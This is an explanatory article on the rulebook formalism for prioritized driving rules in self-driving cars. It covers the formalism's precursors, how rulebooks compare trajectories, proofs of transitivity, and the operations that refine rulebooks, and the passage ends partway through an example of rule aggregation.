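# Rulebooks: a formalism for prioritized driving rules

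## Before 2019: conflicting driving rules and the tools for stating them

In research on self-driving cars, a rulebook is a set of driving rules and a specification of which ones take priority over others. It is used to rank a car's possible actions when none of them satisfies every rule. Engineers at nuTonomy, a self-driving company in Boston, published the formalism in 2019, and other groups have since used it to evaluate recorded driving, plan motion and make decisions under uncertainty. The problem of conflicting driving rules and several parts of the formalism predate 2019.

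Driving rules routinely conflict. Aptiv's *Structured AI and Rulebooks*, an undated page from nuTonomy's later parent company, gives the example of a double-parked truck that a car can pass only by driving across solid lane markings. Obeying the markings could leave the passenger stuck behind the truck for an hour. A human driver checks the oncoming lane and goes round without much thought. The people who write a self-driving car's specification, which states what the car should do, have to make that judgement exact. They must decide whether the car may cross the line at all, and after how long a wait. If the car could just squeeze past inside the lane with thirty centimetres to spare, they must also decide whether that is better or worse than crossing the line and leaving a metre, and whether the answer changes if a cyclist is coming the other way. Each of these decisions requires ranking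 one rule against another, and traffic codes, which legislators wrote for human drivers, leave much of that ranking unstated.

### Planners and cost functions

The planner is the part of the car's software that chooses its motion. It takes an estimate of where the car and everything around it are and produces a trajectory, which is a path with the time the car reaches each point on it. Many planners generate a large number of candidate trajectories, score each one, and send the best to the controller that steers and brakes. In these planners, the score has to account for everything the engineers want the car to respect.

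Trajectories are usually scored with a weighted cost function. Engineers choose what to penalize, measure how much of each a trajectory contains, multiply each amount by a weight and add the results. Suppose the penalty is 1 point for every second of delay, 5 for every second over the line and 3 for every ten centimetres by which the car's clearance from an obstacle falls short of a metre. Waiting forty seconds behind the truck then adds 40 points, crossing the line for four seconds adds 20, and squeezing past at half a metre adds 15. The planner picks the lowest total, so it squeezes past. If the engineers raise the clearance weight from 3 to 5, squeezing past scores 25 and the planner crosses the line instead.

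The method is quick and always returns an answer. Its weakness as a way of stating rules is that every weight sets a rate at which one goal can be traded for another. If mounting the sidewalk adds 100 penalty points, a truck that blocks the lane for two minutes gives the sidewalk route the lower total penalty. Nobody decided that saving a passenger two minutes justifies driving where people walk; the result follows from weights that engineers may have tuned on quite different streets. A larger weight only raises the threshold: at 1,000 points, the truck would have to block the lane for about seventeen minutes.

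### Temporal logic and its yes-or-no answer

Researchers in formal methods, the branch of computer science concerned with proving that systems meet their specifications, wrote driving rules in temporal logic. Its best-known form, linear temporal logic, builds formulas from elementary statements such as "the car is on the sidewalk", connectives such as "and" and "not", and operators for time: always, eventually, next, until. "Never drive on the sidewalk" becomes "always not on the sidewalk", and "get to the destination" becomes "eventually at the destination". An algorithm turns each formula into an automaton, a simple abstract machine that reads the sequence of the car's states and accepts or rejects it. A planner can then search for a motion that the automata accept. A course page, Caltech's *EECI 2020* (2020), points to a 2011 paper in which Wongpiromsarn, Karaman and Frazzoli used this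 logic to express specifications from the Urban Challenge, a contest for driverless cars. Such formulas are exact, and engineers can prove things about them. But as Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues observed in *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013), the standard methods either find a strategy that satisfies the specification or report failure. Behind the double-parked truck, "always stay in the lane" and "eventually arrive" cannot both hold, so these methods would report failure and give the car no motion to follow.

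### Minimum-violation planning

Tůmová and her co-authors, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), proposed finding the trajectory that breaks the rules least. Their motivating cases were a car that leaves its lane to get round a parked vehicle, and Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, under which a robot may disobey an order if a human life is in danger. Each formula carries a reward, which the robot earns if its motion satisfies the formula, and the algorithm finds the motion with the largest total. Because the method still adds everything into one number, several minor rules can together outweigh a major one. Breaking a formula briefly also loses its whole reward, so two seconds in the wrong lane count the same as two minutes.

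Two more papers from the same year, by overlapping groups of authors, dealt with both points. *Least-violating control strategy synthesis with safety rules* (Tůmová, Hall and colleagues, 2013) presents an algorithm that finds a motion that violates only the lowest-priority rules, and for the shortest time. It works on a discrete model, in which the robot moves between a finite number of states. *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2013) extended the idea to continuous motion and is the clearest forerunner of the rulebook.

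They used four rules in three classes. The top class held a single rule, not to drive on the sidewalk. Below it came the rule against crossing a solid centre line, and at the bottom, together, the rules to travel in the correct direction and not to cross a dotted line. To measure how badly a trajectory breaks a rule, they asked which stretches of it one would have to delete for the remainder to comply, and took the cheapest such deletion:

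$$\lambda = \min_{I} \sum_{i \in I} d_i \cdot w$$

Here $I$ is a set of stretches whose removal leaves a compliant trajectory, $d_i$ is the duration of stretch $i$, and $w$ is the rule's weight. Line crossings are instead penalized once per crossing, however long the crossing takes. The planner adds up violations within each class but not across classes, so each trajectory gets a list of three numbers, one per class. It compares these lists lexicographically, so the lower first number wins, the second number matters only if the first numbers are equal, and the third only if the first two are equal. Travel time breaks ties between trajectories that match on all three.

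The planner builds candidate trajectories by sampling random positions. It connects each new position to its neighbours by curves the car can drive and keeps the best known way of reaching each one, so the solution improves the longer the program runs. Reyes Castro and colleagues sketch a proof that with unlimited samples it converges to the best trajectory with probability one. In one of their simulated scenarios, an early solution scored (0, 2, 48.1), with two crossings of a solid line, and a later one scored (0, 1, 25.17). The later solution ranks higher because its second number is lower, regardless of the third.

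The simulations also show a drawback of strict priorities. In a scenario without the solid-line rule, the planner first returned a trajectory scoring (0, 0, 28.3) and, after another minute of computing, one scoring (0, 0, 1.6). The second hardly breaks a rule, but Reyes Castro and colleagues report that its travel cost, 215.8, is much higher. Because travel time only breaks ties, the planner will accept a detour of any length to spend a few seconds less in the wrong direction. Within the bottom class, however, the planner still trades rules off by weight. The dotted-line rule had weight 10 and the direction rule weight 1. With two obstacles in a row, the car stayed in the wrong lane between them because that scored 84.1, lower than the 87.4 for pulling back in and out again. A smaller weight on crossings would have reversed the choice.

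The planner also drove a golf cart on the campus of the National University of Singapore. At about 10 km/h, the cart moved into the oncoming lane to overtake a stalled car and then returned to its own. This solved the truck problem on a real vehicle with an explicit ranking of rules. However, the ranking did not include collisions. The planner discards any stretch of motion that touches an obstacle, which is reasonable for a slow cart that can stop, but it returns no plan when every available motion ends in a collision.

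Work on the approach continued after rulebooks appeared. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, a 2023 survey, presents it as a way to permit "formally justifiable violation" of rules that differ in importance, and *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) cites the 2013 planners among its predecessors.

### nuTonomy, Aptiv and Motional

Emilio Frazzoli, a co-author of all three 2013 papers, was then a professor at MIT. That year he and Karl Iagnemma, a research scientist there, founded nuTonomy, which developed software for driverless taxis. According to Motional (2020), the company opened a robotaxi pilot in Singapore in 2016. In a quarterly report to the City of Boston, the company said it began testing on the city's public roads in January 2017 (nuTonomy, 2018).

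The car-parts maker Delphi announced in October 2017 that it would buy nuTonomy. The price was $400 million, plus up to $50 million later, according to *Autonomous-vehicle startup nuTonomy, co-founded by LIDS alum and faculty member Emilio Frazzoli* (MIT LIDS, 2017). Delphi closed the purchase on 21 November, when nuTonomy had just over 100 employees (Delphi, 2017). Two weeks later Delphi spun off its powertrain business and renamed itself Aptiv (Aptiv, 2017). The 2019 paper therefore lists its authors' affiliation as "nuTonomy, an Aptiv company".

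In September 2019, Aptiv and Hyundai Motor Group agreed to combine their autonomous driving work in an equally owned joint venture, contributing $4 billion in total (Aptiv, 2019). Hyundai Motor Group (2020) announced on 26 March 2020 that the venture was complete, and on 11 August the venture took the name Motional, with Iagnemma as chief executive. Papers on rulebooks from nuTonomy, Aptiv and Motional therefore come from one line of companies.

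### What the 2019 authors found missing

By 2019, engineers could write driving rules exactly, measure how far a trajectory broke them and plan by strict priority. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, including Frazzoli, considered this insufficient to define what a car is supposed to do. Traffic law, which they call vague, is only one source of demands. The car's own limits also matter, since it may have to drive more slowly to give its computers time to process sensor data. Passengers and other drivers expect it to move naturally. Local customs differ too, such as the "Massachusetts left", the habit of turning left ahead of oncoming traffic as the light turns green. Ethics and liability add further demands, which become pressing when a collision is unavoidable and the car can still affect whom it hits and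 who is at fault.

The 2019 paper argued that no existing formalism could hold all of these rules in one specification with a precise hierarchy, in a form exact enough for a regulator to adopt. It acknowledged methods that use fuzzy logic or probabilities to grade how well a system satisfies each rule, but found no such hierarchy in them. The claim slightly overstates what was new, since the planners of 2013 already had both graded violations and a ranking, and the 2019 paper relies on planners of that family to compute trajectories. But those planners had two limitations. They took rules in the form of automata, whereas a limit on impact energy, or a preference that engineers learn from recorded driving, is more naturally a numerical function. They also needed a full ranking of the classes of rules before they could start. A legislature might be willing to put human safety above everything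 without deciding whether clearance matters more than lane keeping, and its specification would need a way to leave that open.

### Words for rankings with gaps

Suppose Maria is looking for a flat and ranks damp as her top concern, the view as her lowest, and rent and the commute in between. Mathematicians call rankings of this kind preorders. A preorder is a relation, read "at least as high as", with two properties. Every item is at least as high as itself, and the relation carries through chains, so if damp is at least as high as rent, and rent is at least as high as the view, then damp is at least as high as the view.

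So far Maria has not related rent to the commute. If she declares that they matter equally, each is at least as high as the other, and they have equal rank. If she has made no such declaration and no ranking follows from the others, the two are incomparable. In both cases neither concern is above the other, but only equal rank reflects a judgement by Maria. If she ranks rent above the commute, she has a total order, which ranks every pair of concerns. From first to last, the order is damp, rent, commute, view.

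A total order of concerns gives a lexicographic order of flats, just as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter and turns to the second only when the first letters match. Suppose two flats are dry, one at €900 a month with a fifty-minute commute and the other at €910 with a ten-minute commute. Maria's order puts the cheaper flat first because the two tie on damp and she ranks rent above the commute, so the forty-minute difference is not considered. If she finds that absurd, she may want to reconsider her order, or perhaps measure rent in steps of fifty euros. If she had left rent and the commute incomparable, neither flat would beat the other, since each is better on one of those two concerns and they tie on damp.

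That result is unsatisfactory for someone who has to sign a lease today, but it can suit someone writing rules for many manufacturers, because it lets each manufacturer choose. Censi and colleagues cite the maxim that "good specifications specify little", and they let the priorities in a rulebook form any preorder. They note that when the priorities form a single ranking from first to last, the rulebook compares trajectories lexicographically, as minimum-violation planners already did.

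## 2019: rules, priorities and how two trajectories are compared

The formalism of Censi and colleagues consists of a set of possible outcomes, a finite set of rules that score them, and a preorder that gives the rules' relative priorities. A single definition combines the scores and priorities into a ranking of outcomes.

### Realizations

A realization is one complete outcome. For a self-driving car it is a "world trajectory", which contains the motion of the car and of every other agent around it. Suppose the car crosses the line to pass the double-parked truck and an oncoming cyclist has to brake. If the car moved the same way but the cyclist turned off beforehand, that would be a different realization. Rules about clearance or collisions need the other agents' motion because the car's path alone does not determine how close it came to anyone.

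A realization includes only what an observer outside the car could measure. It deliberately leaves out the car's internal states, so a rule can score how the car behaved around a cyclist but not whether it detected the cyclist. The same rulebook can therefore apply to two manufacturers with quite different software. However, the whole outcome must be known before it can be scored, which is why Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, describes the 2019 formalism as limited to evaluation after the fact. When the other road users stand still or their movements are known, the car's trajectory determines the realization, so the two terms are interchangeable.

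The mathematics does not depend on driving. For example, *Approximate Multi-Objective Search Under Rulebooks* (Muhammetkulyyev, Salzman and Wongpiromsarn, 2026) treats any path through a graph as a realization.

Censi and colleagues rank all the realizations that are physically possible for the car instead of dividing them into permitted and forbidden ones, and they write that they use "no concept of infeasibility". A car can end up in a situation where every possible outcome is terrible, and it must still act. Temporal-logic planners and the golf cart's 2013 planner gave no plan in such situations. Under a rulebook, a collision is a very bad realization that can still be better or worse than another one.

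### Rules as measures of violation

A rule is a function that gives every realization a number, zero or larger:

$$r : \Xi \to \mathbb{R}_{\geq 0}$$

Here $\Xi$ is the set of realizations. A score of zero means full compliance, and if $r(x) < r(y)$, then $y$ violates the rule more than $x$ does. The definition has no other requirements, so an engineer can derive the formula from first principles or fit it to recorded driving. The word "rule" is also broader here than in law, and can cover passenger comfort and travel time.

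Since no realization is off the table, most of the work in writing a rule goes into scoring the realizations that break it. The 2019 paper illustrates this with a speed limit of 45 km/h. The naive rule gives 0 if the car stays below the limit throughout and 1 otherwise. A more useful rule gives the length of time the car spent above the limit. A further version multiplies that time by the amount by which the car's top speed exceeded 45 km/h. Three invented drives show how much the choice matters:

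| Drive | Yes or no | Seconds over the limit | Seconds × excess of top speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short burst: 2 s over, top speed 60 km/h | 1 | 2 | 30 |
| Slight excess: 10 s over, top speed 47 km/h | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Long and fast: 30 s over, top speed 90 km/h | 1 | 30 | 1,350 |

The yes-or-no rule gives all three the same score. Once a car has broken the limit for a good reason, the rule gives it no reason to slow down again. Counting the seconds spent over the limit favours the short burst over the slight excess, and multiplying those seconds by the excess speed reverses that order.

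The most detailed of these formulas uses the top speed, so a car that spends 29 seconds at 46 km/h and one second at 90 km/h scores 1,350, the same as a car that drives at 90 km/h for all 30 seconds. Adding up the excess second by second would give about 74 in the first case and 1,350 in the second. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) lists integration over time among several ways to turn momentary violations into one score. Another is to take the maximum, which gives a car that reaches at most one metre into the neighbouring lane a score of 1 m on a lane-keeping rule, however long it stays there.

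For collisions with people, Censi and colleagues propose scoring violations by the kinetic energy that the impact transfers to human bodies. Suppose a car can't avoid hitting someone, but can brake hard and hit them at 20 km/h or brake gently and hit them at 40 km/h. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so braking gently scores roughly four times as high. A yes-or-no collision rule would score both as 1. The choice would then depend on a less important rule, and if that rule concerned passenger comfort, the car would brake gently.

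These formulas reintroduce, within a single rule, the kind of trade-off that priorities are meant to control. Multiplying seconds by excess speed makes twenty seconds at 5 km/h over the limit exactly as bad as ten seconds at 10 km/h over. Total kinetic energy makes one severe injury equivalent to several lighter ones with the same total energy. Someone has to choose how these quantities trade off, just as someone has to choose the weights in a cost function. But the trade-offs are between similar quantities, and a metre of clearance is never added to an injury unless an engineer deliberately writes a rule that combines them.

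### Priorities between rules

A rulebook is a finite set of rules with a preorder on that set. Two rules can therefore be related in three ways, and Wongpiromsarn gives examples. Avoiding collisions has strict priority over using turn signals correctly. Staying within the drivable area and respecting the lane direction might have equal rank. The safety of property and the safety of animals might be incomparable, if whoever writes the rulebook chooses not to rank them.

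Because priorities are transitive, two rules of equal rank have the same relations to all other rules. If collision avoidance is above one, it is above the other. Incomparable rules need not have the same relations. In a seven-rule example from the 2019 paper, $r_3$ and $r_4$ have equal rank, and both are below $r_1$, above $r_6$, and incomparable with $r_2$, $r_5$ and $r_7$. The rules $r_1$ and $r_2$ are incomparable, and $r_1$ is above $r_3$ but $r_2$ is not.

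Censi and colleagues use "smaller than" signs for both rules and realizations, but in opposite directions. For rules, $r < r'$ means that $r'$ has the higher priority. For realizations, $x < y$ means that $x$ is strictly better, because a smaller violation is better, and $x \lesssim y$ means that $x$ is at least as good as $y$.

### Comparing two trajectories

The ranking of trajectories that follows from a rulebook is its induced order. The paper defines it as follows:

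$$x \lesssim y \quad \text{if for every rule } r \text{ with } r(x) > r(y) \text{ there is a rule } r' > r \text{ with } r'(x) < r'(y)$$

In other words, wherever $x$ does worse than $y$, it must do better on something more important. As a procedure, the comparison takes three steps:

1. List every rule on which $x$ has a higher score than $y$.
2. For each rule on the list, look for a rule of strictly higher priority on which $x$ has a lower score than $y$. If every rule on the list has one, or the list is empty, then $x$ is at least as good as $y$.
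3. Swap $x$ and $y$ and repeat.

The two answers together give one of four outcomes:

| Is $x$ at least as good as $y$? | Is $y$ at least as good as $x$? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | $x$ is strictly better |
| No | Yes | $y$ is strictly better |
| Yes | Yes | equivalent |
| No | No | incomparable |

The simplest driving example in the paper has a car moving too fast to stop for an obstacle. It can go straight and hit the obstacle, or swerve across a double solid line and hit nothing. The rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing the line. Swerving is at least as good as going straight because it is worse only on the line rule and better on the higher-ranked collision rule. Going straight is not at least as good as swerving because it is worse on the collision rule, and no rule ranks above that one. Swerving is therefore strictly better.

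The word "strictly" in step 2 matters because if the two rules had equal rank, or nobody had ranked them, neither could compensate for the other and the two trajectories would be incomparable. The comparison does not add rules of equal rank together. Wongpiromsarn does describe weighted sums as the case of equal importance, but a weighted sum enters only if someone replaces the two rules with a single combined rule, which is a separate operation on the rulebook.

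The procedure also never compares a score on one rule with a score on another, so seconds, metres and joules need no common unit or conversion weights. Within each rule, only the order of the scores matters, so squaring or doubling every score changes no ranking. For a given victim, a rule that scores speed at impact therefore ranks collisions as the energy rule does, provided the energy transferred rises with the speed. Merging different scores into one does affect rankings, as the yes-or-no rules show, because trajectories that used to differ on a rule now tie and lower rules decide between them.

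### Four ways past an obstacle

To show what happens when some priorities are missing, Censi and colleagues consider four trajectories for a car with an obstacle in its lane. Trajectory $a$ ends at the obstacle. Trajectory $b$ stays in the lane but passes too close to the obstacle. Trajectories $c$ and $d$ cross the lane boundary and leave enough room, and $d$ is longer than $c$.

Four rules score the trajectories. Blockage is 1 if the obstacle stops the car and 0 otherwise. Lane keeping is 1 if the trajectory touches the lane boundary. Clearance is 1 if the car comes closer to the obstacle than a set distance. Path length is the length of the trajectory. The yes-or-no scores simplify the example, and according to the paper they would be continuous functions in practice.

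| Rule | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockage | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lane keeping | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Clearance | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Path length | shortest | second shortest | second longest | longest |

Blockage has the highest priority and path length the lowest. Lane keeping and clearance both lie between them, and the rulebook states no priority between these two. With four trajectories there are six pairs to compare:

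| Pair | The first is worse on | The second is worse on | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$, $b$ | blockage | path length | $b$ is better |
| $a$, $c$ | blockage, clearance | lane keeping, path length | $c$ is better |
| $a$, $d$ | blockage, clearance | lane keeping, path length | $d$ is better |
| $b$, $c$ | clearance | lane keeping, path length | incomparable |
| $b$, $d$ | clearance | lane keeping, path length | incomparable |
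| $c$, $d$ | nothing | path length | $c$ is better |

Trajectory $a$ ranks below all the others because it does worse on blockage, and no rule ranks above blockage. The others are longer, and two of them touch the lane boundary, but blockage has priority over both of those rules. Trajectories $c$ and $d$ tie on every rule except length, so the shorter one ranks higher.

Neither $b$ nor $c$ is at least as good as the other. Trajectory $b$ is worse on clearance, and nothing makes up for this because the two tie on blockage, the only rule ranked above clearance. Trajectory $c$ is worse on lane keeping and path length. Its better clearance makes up for the extra length, because clearance ranks above path length. It does not make up for the worse lane keeping, because the rulebook does not rank clearance above lane keeping, and the tie on blockage does not help either. The same reasoning applies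 to $b$ and $d$.

A trajectory is optimal if no other available trajectory is strictly preferred to it. Here both $b$ and $c$ are optimal, and a car that picks either complies with the specification equally well. Censi and colleagues meant to leave manufacturers this freedom. An engineer who wants to settle the choice can add a priority between lane keeping and clearance.

Incomparable does not mean equally good. Trajectory $b$ is incomparable with both $c$ and $d$, so if it were as good as each of them, $c$ and $d$ would be equally good, but $c$ is strictly better than $d$. For the same reason, a planner cannot resolve incomparability by giving all incomparable trajectories the same grade.

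The distance that counts as too close is a parameter, and the paper suggests learning it from recorded driving so that the car adapts to local habits. The paper claims that such learning never compromises safety, even if someone tampers with the data, as long as the safety rules are at the top of the hierarchy. This is right as far as priorities go, because a lower rule cannot reverse a preference that the safety rules have already settled. But the claim also assumes that the safety rules do not depend on learned parameters and that they measure the right thing.

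### A shorter test

For larger rulebooks, a quicker way to reach the same result is to compare $x$ and $y$ only on the topmost rules where they differ, meaning those with no other differing rule strictly above them. If one trajectory is better on all of these rules, it is strictly better overall. If the topmost rules favour different trajectories, the two are incomparable, and if the trajectories don't differ on any rule, they are equivalent. For $b$ and $c$, the topmost differing rules are clearance, which favours $c$, and lane keeping, which favours $b$, so the two are incomparable.

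This test matches the definition. If $x$ is worse on a topmost differing rule, no higher rule can compensate, so $x$ fails. If $x$ is better on all the topmost differing rules, then any rule on which it is worse lies below one of them, and that one compensates.

Xiao and colleagues describe the 2019 comparison as enumerating every total order compatible with the stated priorities. The 2019 definition contains no such enumeration, but it gives the same ranking. In a total order, the highest-ranking rule on which two trajectories differ determines which one wins, and any of the topmost differing rules can be the highest in some compatible total order. So $x$ wins under every compatible order exactly when all the topmost differing rules favour it. Trajectories $b$ and $c$ are incomparable because $b$ wins if lane keeping comes before clearance and $c$ wins if it comes after. Enumerating the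 orders helps explain incomparability but is an inefficient way to compute it, since ten rules with no stated priorities have more than 3.6 million total orders.

### Why the comparison cannot run in a circle

If an induced order ranked $x$ above $y$, $y$ above $z$, and $z$ above $x$, then whichever of the three a planner chose, another would rank higher. Priorities do not automatically prevent this. *Preference Queries*, a paper on databases, notes that placing one transitive preference above another does not always produce a transitive result.

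An engineer could easily run into the problem by trying to soften a strict priority. Suppose clearance ranks above path length, but the engineer ignores differences in clearance of less than 8 cm. Three trajectories have clearances of 100, 95 and 90 cm and lengths of 32, 31 and 30 m. The 95 cm trajectory beats the 100 cm one because the difference in clearance is too small to count and its path is shorter. The 90 cm trajectory beats the 95 cm one for the same reason. But the 100 cm trajectory beats the 90 cm one because a 10 cm difference does count, so the ranking is circular.

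A rulebook does not allow this construction, because each rule gives each realization one number, and two realizations tie on a rule only if their numbers are equal. The engineer can still make the rule coarser by rounding each clearance down to a multiple of ten centimetres. The 95 cm and 90 cm trajectories then both count as 90, and the ranking is no longer circular: the 100 cm trajectory comes first, then the 90 cm one, then the 95 cm one.

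Censi and colleagues prove that every rulebook induces a preorder on realizations. Every realization is at least as good as itself, because there is no rule on which it is worse than itself. Transitivity takes more work to prove. It requires that if $x \lesssim y$ and $y \lesssim z$, then $x \lesssim z$. Their proof starts from a rule on which $x$ is worse than $z$ and moves to successively higher rules until it reaches one on which $x$ is better than $z$. A shorter proof goes directly to the highest rule in this sequence.

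Let $r$ be any rule on which $x$ is worse than $z$. The goal is to find a rule strictly above $r$ on which $x$ is better than $z$. Consider the collection of rules, among $r$ and all those strictly above it, on which $x$, $y$ and $z$ do not all have the same score. This collection contains $r$, and because the rulebook is finite, it has a member $m$ with no other member strictly above it.

Suppose $x$ were worse than $y$ on $m$. Since $x \lesssim y$, some rule strictly above $m$ would give $x$ a lower score than $y$. That rule would also be above $r$ and would not give all three realizations the same score, so it would belong to the collection, which contradicts the choice of $m$. Therefore $m(x) \leq m(y)$, and the same argument applied to $y$ and $z$ gives $m(y) \leq m(z)$. The three scores are not all equal, so $m(x) < m(z)$. Since $r(x) > r(z)$, $m$ is not $r$, so it must be strictly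 above $r$, which completes the proof.

Finiteness matters only in the step that picks $m$, but the result fails without it. Imagine an endless series of rules, each with priority over the one before, and three realizations with these scores:

| Rules | $x$ | $y$ | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st, 3rd, 5th, … | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2nd, 4th, 6th, … | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Whenever $x$ is worse than $y$ on a rule, the next higher-priority rule favours $x$, so $x \lesssim y$. Whenever $y$ is worse than $z$, the next higher-priority rule favours $y$, so $y \lesssim z$. But $x$ is worse than $z$ on every rule, so $x \not\lesssim z$. No one will write a rulebook like this for a car. The example only shows why the definition requires a finite set of rules, since $\lesssim$ may not be transitive without that requirement.

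Two realizations are equivalent exactly when every rule gives them the same score. If all the scores match, neither realization is worse on any rule, so they are equivalent. Conversely, suppose $x \lesssim y$ and $y \lesssim x$, but some rules score them differently. Take one of those rules with none of the others above it. One realization is worse on this rule, and no higher rule can compensate, because the two tie on all higher rules. That realization is therefore not at least as good as the other, a contradiction. Equivalence is therefore rare when the scores are continuous. If the car drove $c$ again with the same path length but half a second later, these four rules would give both versions the same scores, so they would be equivalent. A fifth rule about travel time would separate them.

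Transitivity also guarantees that a car choosing among finitely many candidates always has an optimal one. If every candidate had a strictly better one, repeatedly moving to a better candidate would eventually lead back to one already visited, and transitivity would make that candidate strictly better than itself.

### Full priority and no priority

Two familiar ways of comparing options are special cases of the induced order. The first is the lexicographic order, which arises when the priorities form a total order. If two trajectories differ on any rule, the highest-priority rule on which they differ then decides between them, so no two trajectories are incomparable. *Approximate solutions to games of ordered preference* (2025) likewise defines the order by the first objective on which two options differ.

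The other special case is a rulebook with no priorities between different rules. Step 2 of the procedure then never finds a higher rule, so $x$ is at least as good as $y$ only if it is no worse on any rule, and strictly better if it also has a lower score on at least one. This is the Pareto order, which the 2019 paper calls the product order. Giving all the rules equal rank produces the same ranking, because again no rule is strictly above another.

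The Pareto order also shows why realizations need a preorder. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) distinguishes the order on lists of scores from the order on the options themselves. Two different options, unlike two different lists of scores, can each be at least as good as the other, because they can have the same scores. A preorder allows this, but a partial order does not.

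Without priorities, few trajectories are comparable. Of the six pairs in the obstacle example, only $c$ and $d$ could still be ranked. Even $a$, which never gets past the obstacle, would be optimal, because no other trajectory is as short. Adding rules makes comparable pairs rarer. If two trajectories differ on ten rules, and each rule is equally likely to favour either one, independently of the other rules, the chance that one of them wins on all ten is 1 in 512.

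Most rulebooks lie between these two cases, and Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues present the induced order, which they call "rule-dominance", as a generalization of both. A theoretical result gives some reason to combine rules this way. *Operators and Laws for Combining Preference Relations* studies a generalized lexicographic rule, in which the priorities come from an ordering of the preferences being combined. It proves that this rule is the only method that meets certain natural conditions, similar to those the economist Kenneth Arrow set for voting systems. The result covers only methods that combine rankings, so it does not count against weighted cost functions, which also use the size of each violation.

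## 2019: operations that refine, merge and extend rulebooks

Leaving priorities open is useful only if later authors can settle them without undoing earlier decisions. A legislature might rank human safety first, a city might add rules about its trams, and a manufacturer might fill in the rest. Censi and colleagues define three operations for this purpose. Priority refinement adds priorities between existing rules, rule aggregation replaces rules of equal rank with one combined rule, and rule augmentation adds a new rule with lower priority than all the others.

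If one realization is strictly better than another, it remains so after any of the three operations, though incomparable realizations may become ranked. A rulebook that keeps every strict preference of another is called a refinement of it.

Suppose a manufacturer refines a regulator's public rulebook, and its car takes a trajectory that is optimal under the refined version. If another available trajectory ranked strictly higher under the regulator's rulebook, it would also rank strictly higher under the refined one, and the car's choice would not be optimal there. The choice is therefore optimal under the regulator's rulebook too, and the regulator can confirm this without seeing the manufacturer's additions.

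Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines*, give the corresponding result for several vehicles that plan around one another, with ships as their test case. They show that refining the ships' preferences can remove Nash equilibria but never add one. A Nash equilibrium is a joint outcome that no ship can improve on by changing only its own course. In one test encounter, revising the rules on fishing vessels removed 42 equilibria, in all of which a power-driven ship had failed to give way to a fishing vessel.

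### Priority refinement

Priority refinement keeps the set of rules and adds relations to the preorder. It must preserve all existing relations, and a rule that ranked strictly above another must still rank strictly above it.

In the obstacle example, $b$, which squeezed past inside the lane, and $c$, which crossed the boundary, were both optimal because the rulebook stated no priority between lane keeping and clearance. Adding that one priority produces a total order, and there are two ways to do it:

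| Rules, highest priority first | Trajectories, best first |
|---|---|
| Blockage, clearance, lane keeping, path length | $c$, $d$, $b$, $a$ |
| Blockage, lane keeping, clearance, path length | $b$, $c$, $d$, $a$ |

Both rows keep the original rulebook's four strict preferences ($b$, $c$ and $d$ over $a$, and $c$ over $d$). They differ only in how $b$ compares with $c$ and $d$. Developers at nuTonomy kept adding priorities until they reached a total order for the planner. This order rules out trajectories that the shared rulebook would have accepted.

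Adding a relation between rules is not a refinement if it removes an existing strict priority. Suppose lane keeping ranks above path length, and an engineer who thinks the car takes needless detours declares path length at least as high as lane keeping. The two rules now have equal rank. Take two trajectories that tie on blockage and clearance, one of 41 m that stays inside the lane and one of 40 m that touches the boundary. The first was strictly better before the change, but afterwards the two are incomparable.

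Adding a single priority between two incomparable rules never undoes an existing strict priority. That could happen only if a chain of priorities already connected the two rules, and then they would not have been incomparable. Problems arise when people add several priorities independently. If a national authority puts clearance above lane keeping and a city puts lane keeping above clearance, a program that records both relations gives the two rules equal rank, which neither authority asked for. Lercher and colleagues use partial orders, in which two different rules cannot have equal rank, and compute the smallest order that contains the old and new priorities. If the combined priorities contain a cycle, no such order exists, and the regulators have to reconcile the priorities in the cycle.

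### Equal rank and rule aggregation

Declaring clearance and lane keeping equal in rank is a priority refinement, since it adds one relation in each direction. But it does not change the ranking of the four trajectories, because the Pareto order still applies to two rules of equal rank. Trajectories $b$ and $c$ therefore remain incomparable.

Giving two rules equal rank can change their ranking against other rules, because rules of equal rank must have the same relations to every other rule. In the seven-rule example, $r_1$ ranked above $r_3$ and $r_2$ did not. Anyone who gives $r_1$ and $r_2$ equal rank also puts $r_2$ above $r_3$, perhaps without noticing.

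Trade-offs come in with rule aggregation. It replaces two rules of equal rank with a single rule

$$r'(x) = f(r_1(x), r_2(x))$$

where $f$ rises strictly with each of its inputs. A weighted sum with positive weights qualifies, and so do many other functions. The combined rule takes over the relations that the two rules had to the rest of the rulebook.

With the yes-or-no scores of the obstacle example, let the combined rule be clearance plus $w$ times lane keeping. Trajectories $a$ and $b$ then score 1, and $c$ and $d$ score $w$. Blockage still puts $a$ last, so the weight only affects the other three:

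| Weight | Scores of $b$, $c$, $d$ | Trajectories, best first |
|---|---|---|
| $w = 0.5$ | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | $c$, $d$, $b$, $a$ |
| $w = 1$ | 1, 1, 1 | $b$, $c$, $d$, $a$ |
| $w = 2$ | 1, 2, 2 | $b$, $c$, $d$, $a$ |

At $w = 1$ the three tie on the combined rule, so path length decides. Any weight below 1 gives the same order as ranking clearance first, and any weight of 1 or more gives the same order as ranking lane keeping first. Merging the rules does nothing here that a strict priority could not, because yes-or-no scores don't distinguish small violations from large ones that could be traded off.

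The results can differ when scores are graded. Suppose clearance is scored by how many centimetres too close the car passes, and lane keeping by how many centimetres it crosses the line. The car can stay in its lane and pass 50 cm too close, cross the line by 30 cm and pass 20 cm too close, or cross by 50 cm and leave the full clearance.

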